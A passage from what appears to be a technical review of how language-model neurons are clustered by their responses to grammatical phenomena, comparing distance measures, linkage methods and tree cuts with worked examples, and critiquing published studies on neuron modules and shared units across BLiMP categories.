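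Jaccard distance, 1 minus the Jaccard index, compares sets instead of scores, so it suits clustering phenomena by the neurons they share. For example, if two phenomena each have 1,310 top units and share half of them, the sets have 655 units in common and 1,965 in total, so the index is 0.33 and the distance is 0.67. To use Jaccard distance on neurons, a researcher would first list the phenomena on which each neuron passes a threshold. With a threshold of 0.15, A and B would have identical lists. With a threshold of 0.5, B and D would both have empty lists, and the index between two empty lists is undefined.

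All of these distances also depend on which phenomena are in the table. Suppose we add a fifth phenomenon on which both A and C score 5, as could happen without the rescaling described in the previous section. The correlation between A and C then rises from −0.99 to 0.93, even though the new column doesn't distinguish them.

Near-duplicate phenomena each add to the distance, so the grammar they share counts for more. Two neurons that differ by 0.5 on all 16 of BLiMP's agreement sets and match elsewhere have a Euclidean distance of 2.0, but two neurons that differ by 0.5 on only the two ellipsis sets have a distance of 0.71. The tree will therefore separate neurons by their response to agreement much more readily than by their response to ellipsis. Averaging the sets within each category before clustering would fix this, but it assumes that the categories are right.

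### Distances between groups

After the first merge, the algorithm needs distances between groups as well as between neurons, and the linkage method defines them:

- Single linkage uses the distance between the two closest members, one from each group.
- Complete linkage uses the distance between the two farthest members.
- Average linkage uses the mean distance over all pairs with one member in each group.
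- Ward's linkage uses the increase in total within-group variation that the merge would cause, where variation is the sum of squared distances from each neuron to its group's mean.

In the Lance-Williams formula, the four methods correspond to these coefficients, where each n is the size of a group:

| Linkage | αᵢ | αⱼ | β | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | −1/2 |
| Complete | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |
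| Average | nᵢ / (nᵢ + nⱼ) | nⱼ / (nᵢ + nⱼ) | 0 | 0 |
| Ward | (nᵢ + nₖ) / (nᵢ + nⱼ + nₖ) | (nⱼ + nₖ) / (nᵢ + nⱼ + nₖ) | −nₖ / (nᵢ + nⱼ + nₖ) | 0 |

To see what difference the choice makes, suppose five neurons score 0, 1, 2.1, 3.3 and 4.6 on a single phenomenon. The gaps between neighbours are 1, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, so the scores are spread almost evenly and form no natural groups.

Every method merges 0 and 1 first. The neuron at 2.1 is 2.1 away from one of them and 1.1 away from the other. With single linkage, the formula gives its distance from the new group as half the sum of these numbers minus half their difference, which is 1.1. With complete linkage it is 2.1, and with average linkage 1.6. The distance between 2.1 and 3.3 is 1.2, so single linkage adds 2.1 to the first group, while the other two methods merge it with 3.3. From there the trees diverge:

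| | Single | Complete | Average | Ward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height of first join | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0.50 |
| Height of second join | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.72 |
| Height of third join | 1.2 | 2.5 | 1.9 | 2.41 |
| Height of last join | 1.3 | 4.6 | 2.8 | 9.63 |
| Result of a cut into two groups | {0, 1, 2.1, 3.3} and {4.6} | {0, 1} and {2.1, 3.3, 4.6} | {0, 1} and {2.1, 3.3, 4.6} | {0, 1} and {2.1, 3.3, 4.6} |

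Single linkage splits off only the last neuron, because it always divides a dataset in two at the widest gap, even if that gap is barely wider than the others. In a large dataset, it tends to produce one huge group and a few isolated neurons, because a chain of intermediate neurons can connect two very different ones.

Complete, average and Ward linkage all return two groups of reasonable size, but they split the data at the second-narrowest gap. Their trees also make the groups look more separate than they are. In Ward's tree, the last join is four times as high as the one before, which a reader could easily take as a sign of two distinct types of neuron.

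Ward's linkage has another tendency that matters for neurons. The variation it adds up can be written as:

Ward distance = (n₁n₂ / (n₁ + n₂)) × (distance between the group means)²

*Parallel Hierarchical Agglomerative Clustering in Low Dimensions* (2025) approximates the Ward distance between two groups, to within a factor of two, as the squared distance between their means times the size of the smaller group. Two large groups can therefore have a large Ward distance even if they are very similar. For example, two groups of 1,000 neurons whose means are 0.1 apart have a Ward distance of 5. A lone neuron at a distance of 1 from the mean of either group has a Ward distance of about 1 from that group, so it merges first despite being ten times as far away. Ward's method therefore tends to produce groups of similar size, and a rare type of neuron may end up in a large group that it doesn't resemble.

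Ward's linkage also assumes Euclidean distance. *Methods of Hierarchical Clustering* (2011) divides linkage methods into those that have a graph representation, such as single linkage, and those that describe each group by a centre. Ward's method is in the second class because it measures variation around each group's mean. *Applicability and Interpretability of Hierarchical Agglomerative Clustering With or Without Contiguity Constraints* (2019) credits Wishart with showing in 1969 that Ward's method fits the Lance-Williams formula, but the formula gives the correct result only if the initial distances are squared Euclidean distances. A program will still produce a normal-looking tree if it is given other values.

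Fortunately, there is an easy way to combine Ward's linkage with correlation. Subtract each neuron's mean score from its profile, then divide the profile by its length. The squared Euclidean distance between two such profiles x and y is:

d² = ‖x‖² + ‖y‖² − 2(x · y) = 1 + 1 − 2r = 2(1 − r)

Ward's method on these profiles groups neurons by correlation and is mathematically sound. It may not be sound with absolute correlation, because points in space whose squared distances equal 2(1 − |r|) do not always exist.

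Some other linkage methods, such as centroid linkage, which uses the distance between group means, can produce a tree in which a later join is lower than an earlier one. If three neurons are at the corners of a triangle with sides of 1, the first two merge at a height of 1, but their midpoint is only 0.87 from the third neuron. The second join is then lower than the first, so it is unclear what a cut at 0.9 would mean. *Ward's Hierarchical Clustering Method* gives the condition that prevents these inversions, called reducibility. When the two closest groups merge, the new group must be no nearer to any third group than the nearer of the two was. Single, complete, average and Ward linkage all satisfy this condition.

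### Cutting the tree

The tree contains a grouping for each number of groups, from n single neurons to one group of n, and the researcher cuts the tree to select one. With a fixed-height cut, the researcher chooses a distance and keeps only the joins below it. The number of groups depends on both the data and the linkage method. In the example with five neurons, a cut at a height of 2 produces one group with single linkage, two with average linkage and three with complete linkage.

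The height is easiest to interpret with complete linkage, where it limits how different two neurons in the same group can be. With single linkage, it limits how similar two neurons in different groups can be. Average linkage guarantees neither limit. It forms the group {2.1, 3.3, 4.6} at a height of 1.9, although the neurons at 2.1 and 4.6 are 2.5 apart. At that height, the neurons at 1 and 2.1 are still in different groups, although they are only 1.1 apart.

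With a fixed-number cut, the researcher chooses the number of groups, and the program undoes the last few joins to produce them. This makes sense when a theory predicts the number. Without such a theory it is risky, because a researcher who chooses four will get four groups even if the data contain forty or none.

Both of these methods cut the whole tree at the same height, which is a problem if some groups are much tighter than others. A dynamic tree cut instead divides each branch or leaves it whole based on that branch's structure, so it can keep both tight and loose clusters. It can also leave some neurons ungrouped. The researcher has to set a minimum group size and a parameter for how readily branches divide, so the number of groups still depends partly on those choices.

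To measure how much these choices change the result, researchers can compare two groupings with the adjusted Rand index (ARI). It counts pairs of neurons:

ARI = (S − E) / (M − E)

S is the number of pairs together in both groupings, a is the number together in the first, b is the number together in the second, and N is the total number of pairs. The value of S expected by chance is E = ab/N, and the value it would have if the groupings were identical is M = (a + b)/2.

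Suppose a new set of sentences gave the five neurons scores of 0, 1.3, 2.5, 3.6 and 4.6. None of them has moved by more than 0.4, but complete linkage now puts the middle neuron with the two below it instead of the two above. Five neurons form 10 pairs. Each grouping puts 4 pairs together, and 2 pairs are together in both, so E = 1.6, M = 4, and:

ARI = (2 − 1.6) / (4 − 1.6) = 0.17

Without the correction for chance the agreement would look better, since the two groupings treat 6 of the 10 pairs in the same way.

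The index can also compare two methods on the same data. With the original scores, single linkage puts 6 pairs together and complete linkage puts 4 together, with 2 pairs in common. This gives E = 2.4, M = 5 and an ARI of −0.15, so these two standard methods agree less than expected by chance.

### What published studies chose

In *Analyzing Redundancy in Pretrained Transformer Models*, Dalvi, Sajjad and colleagues (2020) clustered units directly, which few published studies have done. They recorded the activations of all 9,984 residual-stream units of BERT, an early transformer, on about 44,000 words of text, and did the same for XLNet, a similar model. They then clustered the units using absolute correlation and average linkage. They correlated activations on individual words rather than sensitivity profiles, so the groups contain units whose activations rise and fall together for any reason,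 linguistic or not.

Absolute correlation suits their purpose of finding redundant units. A unit and its mirror image carry the same information for the simple classifiers they trained on the activations, so one of the two can be removed. They cut the tree at a fixed height, mainly 0.3 or 0.7, which they describe as controlling the maximum distance between any two units in a cluster. Average linkage doesn't enforce that maximum, so a cluster may contain pairs that are less similar than the threshold suggests. At 0.7, two groups can merge when the average absolute correlation between their members is as low as 0.3. A group at this height may be good enough for removing redundant units, but it would be weak evidence that its members have the same function.

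Dalvi and colleagues also tried clustering with k-means and DBSCAN and noticed no real difference in the clusters. This is reassuring, but they mention it only in a footnote and give no measure of agreement such as the ARI.

The other studies cluster something other than neurons. Miaschi, Brunato and colleagues (2020), in *Linguistic Profiling of a Neural Language Model*, clustered 68 features of sentences, such as sentence length and the depth of the syntactic tree. For each feature, they trained a model on each of BERT's 12 layers to predict the feature from that layer's activations, then used the 12 accuracy scores as the feature's profile. They clustered these profiles using Euclidean distance and Ward's linkage, and found that the clusters mixed features from different traditional linguistic categories.

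The choice of distance may partly explain this result. As with neurons A and B, Euclidean distance separates two features whose accuracy peaks in the same layers if one is much easier to predict than the other. Miaschi and colleagues describe the first cluster as containing features with similar scores. Using correlation distance would have tested a different question, whether BERT handles features of the same category in the same layers, and the answer could be different.

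Han and colleagues clustered their 46 tasks by the neurons the tasks share. They turned the table of Jaccard overlaps into a graph that links each task to its five nearest neighbours, then applied average linkage. They cut the resulting tree into four groups to match the four domains in their theory, and the groups had an ARI of 0.78 with those domains. Because they fixed the number of groups in advance, this is evidence that the best four-way division resembles the theory, but not that four is the right number.

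The number of neighbours could also matter. The smallest domain has eight tasks, so every task's five neighbours can all come from its own domain. With ten neighbours, every task in the three smaller domains would have to link to at least one task outside its domain. The description of the method also doesn't specify whether the graph replaces the distances or only restricts which tasks can merge, and the two options could produce different trees.

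Ernst, Linhardt and colleagues (2026) use a dynamic cut in *Distributed Sparse Interventions in Language Models*, which looks for small sets of units that can steer a model towards a concept. The units are outputs of attention heads, not MLP neurons. For 150 concepts in Gemma-2-9B, the researchers compared sets of 256 units using Jaccard distance and average linkage. They set the minimum cluster size to three and chose a parameter that favours many small clusters, which gave 26 clusters and left 15 concepts unassigned. The number of clusters therefore depends as much on these settings as on the model.

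Their data also illustrate why a fixed cut height doesn't transfer well between studies. A core of 81 units appears in more than 80% of the sets. Two concepts that shared only these 81 units would have a Jaccard index of 0.19, whereas two unrelated tasks in Han and colleagues' study typically have an index of about 0.03. A height that separates related from unrelated items in one study could merge almost everything, or nothing, in the other.

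These are the choices side by side:

| Study | What it clusters | Distance | Linkage | Cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dalvi and colleagues | 9,984 residual-stream units per model | Absolute correlation | Average | Fixed height |
| Miaschi and colleagues | 68 linguistic features | Euclidean | Ward | No rule stated |
| Han and colleagues | 46 tasks | Jaccard overlap, through a nearest-neighbour graph | Average | Four groups |
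| Ernst and colleagues | 150 concepts | Jaccard | Average | Dynamic |
| *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* | 7 languages, separately for each neuron | Overlap of activation distributions | Equivalent to single | Two groups |

Only the last of the five studies reports a systematic comparison. It splits the languages into two groups, as described in the previous section, exactly as single linkage does when cut at the widest gap. It counts a neuron as a language neuron only if that gap is wide enough. This condition removes the main weakness of single linkage, because a neuron with evenly spaced scores, like the line of five, would fail it.

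An appendix reports tests of changes to the method on Llama-3.1-8B. Replacing single linkage with average linkage (Jaccard index 0.99) or complete linkage (0.96) selected almost the same neurons. Replacing the overlap measure with three other measures of how much two distributions differ in shape also had little effect, with Jaccard indices from 0.92 to 0.99.

The results changed much more with Wasserstein-1 and energy distance, which both grow with the size of the activations. The Jaccard index fell to 0.47 and 0.58, and the number of single-language neurons rose from 2,972 to 5,603 and 4,797. The new selections were also worse. On Wikipedia text, disabling the original neurons damaged the target language 198 times as much as other languages. This ratio was 81 and 120 for the two new selections, and keeping only their top 2,972 neurons raised it to just 117 and 156. According to the paper,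 this is because these distances favour neurons with highly variable activations over neurons that distinguish languages well. Euclidean distance has a similar weakness in the example with neurons A to D, where it groups by strength instead of preference.

The choice of linkage method can matter more when groups are less distinct. The study divides only seven languages at a time, and it keeps only the roughly 3,600 of the model's 458,000 neurons whose languages are well separated. Any reasonable linkage method will find a wide gap. Clustering thousands of neurons with intermediate profiles is much closer to the example of the line of five scores, where the methods did not all agree. Agreement between methods also doesn't prove that there is a gap, since complete, average and Ward linkage all divided that line in the same place.

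The study also checked its choice of two groups, which few studies do. It looked for a second, equally clear division within the larger group of languages and found one in only 50 of the selected neurons, or 1.4%. Researchers who fix the number of groups when clustering neurons could run a similar check.

### Which choice suits which question?

Cosine distance on rescaled scores is a sensible default for finding out which kinds of neuron a model has. It groups strong and weak neurons that have the same preferences, and it separates generalists from specialists. Correlation distance is better for comparing only relative preferences, ignoring each neuron's general responsiveness. Euclidean distance is appropriate when response strength matters, as in a search for a small set of neurons with unusually large responses to a phenomenon.

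Average linkage with a fixed-height cut suits these distances reasonably well because it lets groups differ in size and leaves unusual neurons on their own. Complete linkage is safer for summarising each group in a single description, because it limits how far any member can be from the others. Ward's linkage works best when the researcher expects a few groups of similar size, which is a strong assumption for neurons because agreement neurons could easily far outnumber ellipsis neurons.

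Single linkage with a minimum gap is the most direct way to test whether a gap exists, though noise can fill a real gap with stray neurons. A fixed number of groups and an ARI suit tests of a theory that specifies the groups in advance. Dynamic cuts are more useful for exploration, where a researcher wants candidate groups to examine and doesn't need the exact number of groups to be meaningful.

Five distances, four linkage methods and three kinds of cut give 60 combinations, not counting thresholds and other settings. Someone who tries many of them and publishes the tidiest tree is likely to find modules in almost any data. Fixing the procedure before looking at the groups prevents this. Where that isn't practical, researchers can report the ARI between the chosen grouping and the main alternatives, which would at least show how much the groups depend on the procedure.

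## What groups appear when neurons are clustered?

Few studies have grouped the units of a language model, and their results look very different. One found about 1,500 small groups of near-duplicates in BERT, while another divided all the MLP neurons of Qwen2.5 into as few as five modules. Much of the difference comes from what data each study clustered and how it set the number of groups.

### General and specialised neurons in Qwen3

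*Neuron-Level Linguistic Selectivity in LLMs via Minimal Pairs* is the only one of these studies that clusters neurons by their scores on minimal pairs. It reports that the most sensitive neurons include both domain-specific clusters, which presumably respond to one kind of phenomenon, and domain-general clusters, which respond to many. In Qwen3, average sensitivity to syntax and morphology (the forms of words) peaked in early layers, while sensitivity to concepts and to phenomena involving both syntax and meaning peaked in middle to late layers.

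The layer peaks are the more secure finding because averaging over thousands of neurons removes much of the noise in individual scores. The clusters are harder to assess because the published abstract does not give the distance measure, linkage method, cut or number of clusters, and mentions no null model or ablation.

It also doesn't specify how the method ranks neurons by sensitivity, which could determine how many generalists appear. In the first invented table of neurons A to D, the generalist D has the highest average score (0.6, against 0.4 for A and B and about 0.2 for C), but it ranks last by best score on any single phenomenon. Selecting the top neurons by average score would therefore yield mostly generalists, while selecting them by best score would yield mostly specialists from the same model.

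### Redundant units in BERT and XLNet

Dalvi and colleagues clustered the residual-stream units of BERT and XLNet, then kept one random unit from each cluster to see how many units were duplicates. They trained classifiers on the remaining units for 11 tasks, such as identifying parts of speech and judging whether a review is positive. Cutting the clustering tree at 0.7 let them discard 85% of BERT's units and 92% of XLNet's with no loss of average accuracy. Since one unit remained per cluster, BERT had about 1,500 clusters, averaging roughly 7 units each, and XLNet had about 800, averaging roughly 12.

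This is evidence of redundancy, which is different from modularity. Any member of a redundant group can replace the others, while the members of a module may do different parts of one job. For agreement, one neuron might detect a plural subject, another might be unaffected by a noun between the subject and the verb, and a third might raise the probability of "are". Their activations could be almost uncorrelated, and keeping only one of them would destroy the ability. A model could also be redundant without being modular, for example if it contained seven copies of every unit but no larger groups.

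The accuracy test is also quite lenient. For several tasks, Dalvi and colleagues could select fewer than 100 units and still keep over 97% of the performance. A set of 1,500 units is far larger than that, so good accuracy doesn't prove that the clustering put the right units together.

At a stricter cut of 0.3, about 95% of the clusters contained only units from the same layer or adjacent layers. Some of these clusters are probably each a single coordinate of the residual stream, counted once per layer. MLP neurons don't carry over between layers, so we shouldn't expect 85% of them to be redundant too.

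### Modules across a whole model

In *Discovering Decoupled Function Modules in Large Language Models*, Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) grouped every MLP neuron in three Qwen2.5 models, with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. They ran the models on 7,000 prompts from seven categories: coding, mathematics, linguistics, knowledge, translation, ethics and writing. For each neuron and prompt, they averaged the absolute value of the activation over all tokens. They then standardised each neuron's averages to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 across prompts.

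Their method groups neurons and prompts at the same time. Each module k consists of a set of neurons Uₖ and a set of prompts Sₖ, and the aim is to maximise:

objective = ξ × B

Here ξ is the average activation of neurons on the prompts in their own module. B measures how evenly sized the K modules are:

B = K / (1/(|U₁||S₁|) + … + 1/(|U_K||S_K|))

The researchers choose K in advance. An algorithm called IterD then searches for a good grouping:

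1. Start with a rough grouping, for example from k-means.
2. Take each neuron in turn and move it to the module that gives the highest objective, keeping the prompts where they are.
3. Do the same for each prompt, keeping the neurons where they are.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing moves.

Yu and colleagues clustered neurons in the 3-billion-parameter model into five modules, which they labelled role-playing, information retrieval, non-English, writing, and maths and code. The labels became more specific as the number of modules increased. With ten modules, there was one for algorithmic programming; with twenty, there were separate modules for debugging and for software and systems instead. In the ten-module clustering, neurons for direct queries were most numerous in layers 1 and 2 and those for algorithmic programming in layer 23, while those for translation and linguistics were spread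 fairly evenly across the layers.

Yu and colleagues describe the change from broad to specific labels as a hierarchy. In a dendrogram, small groups always nest inside larger ones. IterD runs separately for each K, so the programming neurons at K = 20 don't have to come from the programming module at K = 10. If they do, that could be stronger evidence of a hierarchy than nesting in a dendrogram. But the researchers infer the hierarchy from the labels and from two-dimensional maps of the neurons, and don't report how many neurons stayed together.

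They compared IterD with five standard methods, including Ward's linkage. For the costlier methods, they first used k-means to reduce the neurons to 10,000 group centres. They also trained a classifier to predict the category of a prompt from the average activation of each module, and tested it on 1,400 new prompts. These are some of the results for the 7-billion-parameter model, with the objective in millions:

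| Modules | Objective, IterD | Objective, Ward | Accuracy, IterD | Accuracy, Ward | Accuracy, k-means |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64.6 | 15.0 | 60.0% | 52.5% | 51.2% |
| 10 | 25.2 | 9.8 | 75.4% | 73.0% | 70.7% |
| 15 | 13.8 | 0.3 | 82.4% | 76.5% | 79.1% |
| 20 | 9.0 | 0.5 | 81.8% | 78.9% | 79.3% |

IterD's lead on the objective means little, since it is the only method that tries to maximise it. Accuracy on new prompts is a fairer test, and IterD's lead there is much smaller. At K = 15 its objective is 46 times that of Ward's linkage, but its accuracy is only 6 points higher. Very different groupings of the neurons seem to carry much of the same information about the prompts, so accuracy can't show which grouping is right. Yu and colleagues didn't test a random grouping, which would have shown how much accuracy comes from having 15 averages of any kind.

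The method also largely determines the sizes of the modules. The maximum possible B is the number of neurons times the number of prompts, divided by K². The 7-billion-parameter model has about 530,000 MLP neurons, so its maximum for five modules is about 148.5 million. IterD reached 145.2 million in that case, and at least 95% of the maximum for every model and every K. The modules must therefore be nearly equal in size, regardless of the model.

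This can hide real groups. Suppose a small model has 100 neurons, and we run it on 100 prompts. Ninety neurons are active only on the 90 prose prompts, and the other ten only on the ten verse prompts. The correct grouping has an average activation of 0.37 and a balance of 198, so its objective is 72. If we move 40 prose neurons and 40 prose prompts into the verse module, making the two modules equal in size, the average activation falls to 0.067 but the balance rises to 2,500. The objective is then 167, so this wrong grouping scores much higher than the correct one.

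The rules also guarantee that the modules are "decoupled", because they assign every neuron to exactly one module. A generalist like D goes into whichever module fits it best. Yu and colleagues present this as a simplification that captures each neuron's primary function, which is reasonable, but it means the lack of overlap isn't a finding about Qwen2.5.

The choice of prompts may also have shaped the modules. Yu and colleagues kept only prompts that belonged to a single category, which removed many of the intermediate cases that could have blurred the boundaries. A useful control would be to cluster the prompts by text similarity alone and see whether the same groups appear. Han and colleagues ran this kind of control on their task clusters and concluded that prompt similarity didn't explain them.

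Yu and colleagues didn't disable any of the modules, so their results don't show that the writing module is necessary for writing. *Negative pre-activations differentiate syntax* reports a similar test, but on neurons selected by the shape of their output distributions rather than by clustering. Setting those neurons' negative inputs to zero sharply reduced performance on BLiMP. Doing the same to a much larger set of other neurons, chosen to cause a similar loss in general text prediction, left grammar largely intact but did more damage on non-grammatical benchmarks.

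### Do real groups beat random ones?

*Emergent Modularity in Pre-trained Transformers* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2023), an earlier study, did compare its groups with random ones. It examined two models with different kinds of groups. Switch Transformer is a mixture of experts, so some of its MLPs consist of separate blocks of neurons, called experts, and each token passes through only one of them. T5 has ordinary MLPs, so the researchers used correlations among its neurons to divide them into 16 groups per layer. Neither grouping used information about linguistic functions, so the grouping method didn't guarantee a match between groups and functions.

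The researchers scored each neuron on 576 yes-or-no distinctions. Of these, 529 were between two senses of a word, 39 were between true and false statements of fact, and 8 came from language tasks such as judging acceptability. For each distinction, they took the top 1% of neurons in a layer and counted how many fell in each group. They called a group "functional" if random placement would put that many top neurons in it less than once in 1,000 times.

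| Grouping | Functional for word senses | Functional for facts | Functional for tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5, random groups | 25.2% | 6.1% | 0.7% |
| T5, groups from correlations | 33.8% | 21.4% | 12.0% |
| Switch Transformer, random groups | 22.6% | 5.2% | 0.3% |
| Switch Transformer, its own experts | 35.4% | 26.0% | 21.9% |

A quarter of T5's random groups passed a test that only 0.1% should pass. The test treats the 529 word-sense distinctions as independent, but many of the same neurons rank highly for several of them, so a random group containing a few of these neurons will look specialised. The 33.8% figure exceeds the rate for random groups by a fairly small margin, so it is not strong evidence of modules for word meaning. The evidence is much better for facts and tasks.

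Zhang and colleagues also added noise to the activations of T5's experts, this time with 96 groups per layer. Disrupting 10% of the groups in the last four layers, or about 3% of all groups, lowered average accuracy by nearly 30%, to around the level of random guessing. Above 6%, disrupting whole groups hurt performance more than disrupting the same number of individually high-scoring neurons, which they interpret as a sign that neurons in a group cooperate. However, they had chosen groups that scored well across four datasets, and disrupting them also hurt performance on five others. This suggests that the groups are important for many abilities rather than each serving a separate one.

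The groups' functions also settled early in training, after about 15% of the steps, compared with about 75% for individual neurons. We would expect a group's score to settle sooner because it is an average, but random groups took longer to settle than the real ones. That difference is some of the best evidence here that a grouping captures something about the model. Qiu, Huang and Fu (2023), in *Unlocking Emergent Modularity in Large Language Models*, later fine-tuned ordinary models as mixtures of experts built from such groups, without adding any parameters.

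None of this shows whether the model has groups for particular rules of grammar. Zhang and colleagues did not study syntax as a separate function, and they note that real modules could differ in size or nest inside larger ones, which equal-sized experts can't capture.

### What do the groups have in common?

| Study | Units | Input to the grouping | Number of groups | Main checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
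| *Neuron-Level Linguistic Selectivity in LLMs via Minimal Pairs* | Most sensitive neurons in Qwen3's peak layers | Scores on minimal pairs | Not stated in the abstract | None stated in the abstract |
| Dalvi and colleagues | Residual-stream units of BERT and XLNet | Activations on words | About 1,500 and 800 | Accuracy with one unit per cluster |
| Yu and colleagues | All MLP neurons of three Qwen2.5 models | Average activations on prompts | 5 to 20, chosen in advance | Five other methods, classifying new prompts |
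| Zhang and colleagues | MLP neurons of T5 and Switch Transformer | Correlations, or the model's own experts | 16 per layer | Random groups, untrained models, added noise |

The most consistent pattern is that neurons' groupings and functions vary with depth. BERT's clusters rarely span distant layers, and the Qwen studies find different functions at different depths. Zhang and colleagues found that the best neurons for tasks were in later layers, although depth made little difference for word senses and facts. Neurons in the same layer process the same vectors, so some of these groups may mostly reflect which layer the neurons are in. Researchers could check this by calculating the ARI between clusters and layers, or by clustering each layer separately.

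The studies agree much less on what the groups are for. Yu and colleagues found groups that match broad types of prompt, Dalvi and colleagues found groups of near-duplicate neurons, and only the Qwen3 paper reports groups that match linguistic phenomena. The claim that neurons fall into groups for particular kinds of grammar therefore rests mainly on that one workshop paper.

### How much of a label comes from the data?

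Calling a group an "agreement cluster" can simply mean that its members score higher on agreement than on other phenomena, which the table of scores shows. But the label also suggests that the neurons help the model make verbs agree, and that they don't respond equally strongly to something outside the benchmark. The scores can't establish either claim.

A cluster can appear to specialize in agreement by chance. Suppose a researcher names each cluster after the BLiMP set on which it has the highest average score. Since 16 of the 67 sets test agreement, a cluster with a random profile has a 24% chance of being named an agreement cluster. With ten such clusters, the chance that at least one gets that name is about 93%. An agreement cluster is therefore unremarkable unless its scores are consistently high across several agreement sets and on new sentences.

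A "domain-general cluster" is even easier to misread, because its average profile can be flat even when its neurons are specialized. If three neurons each score 0.9 on a different phenomenon and 0 on the other two, their average is 0.3 on all three, although none of them is general. This could easily happen in a cluster of neurons that fit nowhere else. Plotting each neuron's profile would reveal the problem. Even if the neurons are all general, they might respond to any unlikely word rather than to grammar specifically.

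Yu and colleagues obtained their labels by giving a language model the prompts that most strongly activated each module and asking what those prompts had in common. This assumes that the prompts share something, and a capable model can usually find a theme. Some of the resulting labels, such as "non-English", are easy to verify, but others involve more interpretation. In an example response for five modules, the model described one category as short, direct inputs, which appears to correspond to the module labelled "information retrieval".

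Prompt length alone could produce such a module. For example, a neuron might have an activation of 100 on the first token of any prompt and 1 on every other token. Its average would be 10.9 on a prompt of 10 tokens and 1.2 on a prompt of 500 tokens, so it would appear to specialize in short queries even if it retrieved no information.

Some studies avoid this problem by choosing the label first. In *On the Analogy between Human Brain and LLMs*, Saki Norouzi, Masjedi and Hitzler (2025) looked for neurons in Llama-3-8B that influence the prediction of nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs. In each layer, they took the 100 neurons that most often ranked among the most influential for each part of speech, then kept those whose counts differed significantly from the overall mix of words. The label "verb neuron" therefore describes how they selected a neuron, and doesn't show whether verb neurons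 form a distinct group. A neuron can appear on several of the lists, and because the researchers looked for only these four kinds, they would have missed any others.

An, Song and colleagues (2025) also chose the boundaries of the groups they call sentence neurons and phrase neurons in *Hierarchical Frequency Tagging Probe (HFTP)*. They gave six models a stream of four-word sentences, each made of two two-word phrases, and looked for MLP neurons whose activations repeated every four words or every two. To qualify, a neuron's activations had to show a stronger repeating pattern than shuffled versions of them, and the difference between its responses to normal and scrambled word order had to be at least two standard deviations above the average neuron's. In a bell-shaped distribution, about 2% of neurons meet the second condition even if there is no gap between them and the rest. The scrambled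 sentences do make the labels more credible, since they contain the same words without the structure.

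## Which phenomena share neurons, and what happens when those neurons are disabled?

More studies compare phenomena by the neurons they share than cluster the neurons themselves. Some of the comparison studies also disable the neurons they find to see which abilities suffer. One recent large-scale study found that different kinds of agreement share many units, while phenomena within most other grammatical categories share few or none. Another found that language tasks rely on largely different neurons from arithmetic, physical reasoning and social reasoning.

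### Agreement and the rest of grammar

Kryvosheieva and colleagues compared the top 1% of units for every pair of BLiMP's 67 sets, in seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. Two random selections would share 1% of their units. These are the averages for pairs within a category and for pairs that cross a category boundary:

| Category | What it tests | Overlap within category | Overlap with other categories |
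|---|---|---|---|
| Determiner-noun agreement | "these cats" | 68.9% | 10.1% |
| Subject-verb agreement | "the cats annoy" | 40.3% | 9.5% |
| Anaphor agreement | "Katherine can't help herself" | 23.1% | 7.8% |
| Ellipsis | Leaving out a repeated noun | 13.6% | 4.5% |
| Filler-gap dependencies | A question word and its gap | 13.2% | 5.2% |
| Control and raising | Words such as "seem" and "likely" | 13.1% | 6.8% |
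| Argument structure | Which nouns a verb can take | 12.6% | 7.3% |
| Negative polarity items | "Ever" and "any" | 6.8% | 3.5% |
| Binding | What "himself" can refer to | 6.5% | 5.2% |
| Island effects | Phrases that a question word can't move out of | 4.9% | 2.3% |
| Irregular forms | "Broke" and "broken" | 4.3% | 5.7% |
| Quantifiers | Where "every" or "at least" can appear | 2.1% | 3.0% |

Agreement stands out from the other nine categories, where pairs of test sets average 8.6% overlap in units within a category and 4.8% across categories. For irregular forms and quantifiers, pairs within the category share fewer units than pairs that cross its boundary. BLiMP's groupings may explain this. Its quantifier sets test two unrelated rules, one for sentences that begin with "there" and one for phrases such as "at least". The irregular forms category contains only two sets, so its within-category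 figure comes from a single pair.

The paper reports the overall difference as significant (t = 2.07, p = 0.03). A Welch test on the 12 pairs of averages in the table gives the same t, but p is 0.03 only if the test is one-sided, and about 0.06 if it is two-sided. This weakens the general claim that BLiMP's categories match something in the models, but not the claim about agreement, where the differences are much larger. The three agreement categories also came first when the researchers selected 0.5% or 5% of units.

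The 68.9% for determiner-noun agreement is the least surprising figure, because its eight sets include near-duplicates. Two of them, which differ only in whether the noun or the determiner changes, overlap by 86%, the most of any pair. Overlap between different kinds of agreement is better evidence, since those sets have different templates. Subject-verb agreement shares 23.2% of its units with other kinds of agreement and 6.8% with the rest of BLiMP. The corresponding figures are 22.1% and 8.2% for determiner-noun agreement, and 15.3% and 5.7% for anaphor agreement.

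Agreement itself may not be what these sets have in common. Kryvosheieva and colleagues emphasise that the 13.3% overlap with their word-swap control is lower than the overlap between kinds of agreement. But it is only two percentage points lower than the figure for anaphor agreement, and about twice the overlap between agreement and other kinds of grammatical error.

The position of the error could also matter. In many agreement sets, the critical word comes just before the full stop, as in "Katherine can't help herself", and the researchers read the activations at the last token. Units that respond to any odd word near the end of a sentence could therefore appear on several agreement lists. The control can't rule this out because it replaced the first noun, which usually comes earlier. Adding a neutral phrase to the end of every sentence would be a simple way to test this.

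No unit appeared on all 67 lists in any model, and the researchers conclude that language models have no generic units for processing syntax. However, one unit in Gemma appeared on 52 lists, compared with fewer than one expected by chance. That unit is close to generic, and it would help to know how many others appear on nearly as many lists.

At the other extreme, one agreement set and one island set shared only 0.05% of their units, far less than chance, probably because agreement units lie mostly in the final layers and island units in the first ones. Agreement relied mainly on MLP outputs, while negative polarity items, binding and filler-gap dependencies relied on attention outputs. Kryvosheieva and colleagues suggest that MLPs handle local dependencies and attention handles long-distance ones.

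### Does agreement hold together in other languages?

The researchers repeated the comparison in Russian and Chinese, using only Gemma, which supports both:

| Kind of agreement | Overlap within category | Overlap with other kinds of agreement | Overlap with other phenomena |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russian: anaphor | 45.9% | 26.3% | 16.6% |
| Russian: noun phrase | 39.3% | 26.3% | 19.2% |
| Russian: floating quantifier | 25.1% | 24.3% | 17.1% |
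| Russian: subject-predicate | 21.4% | 22.3% | 15.6% |
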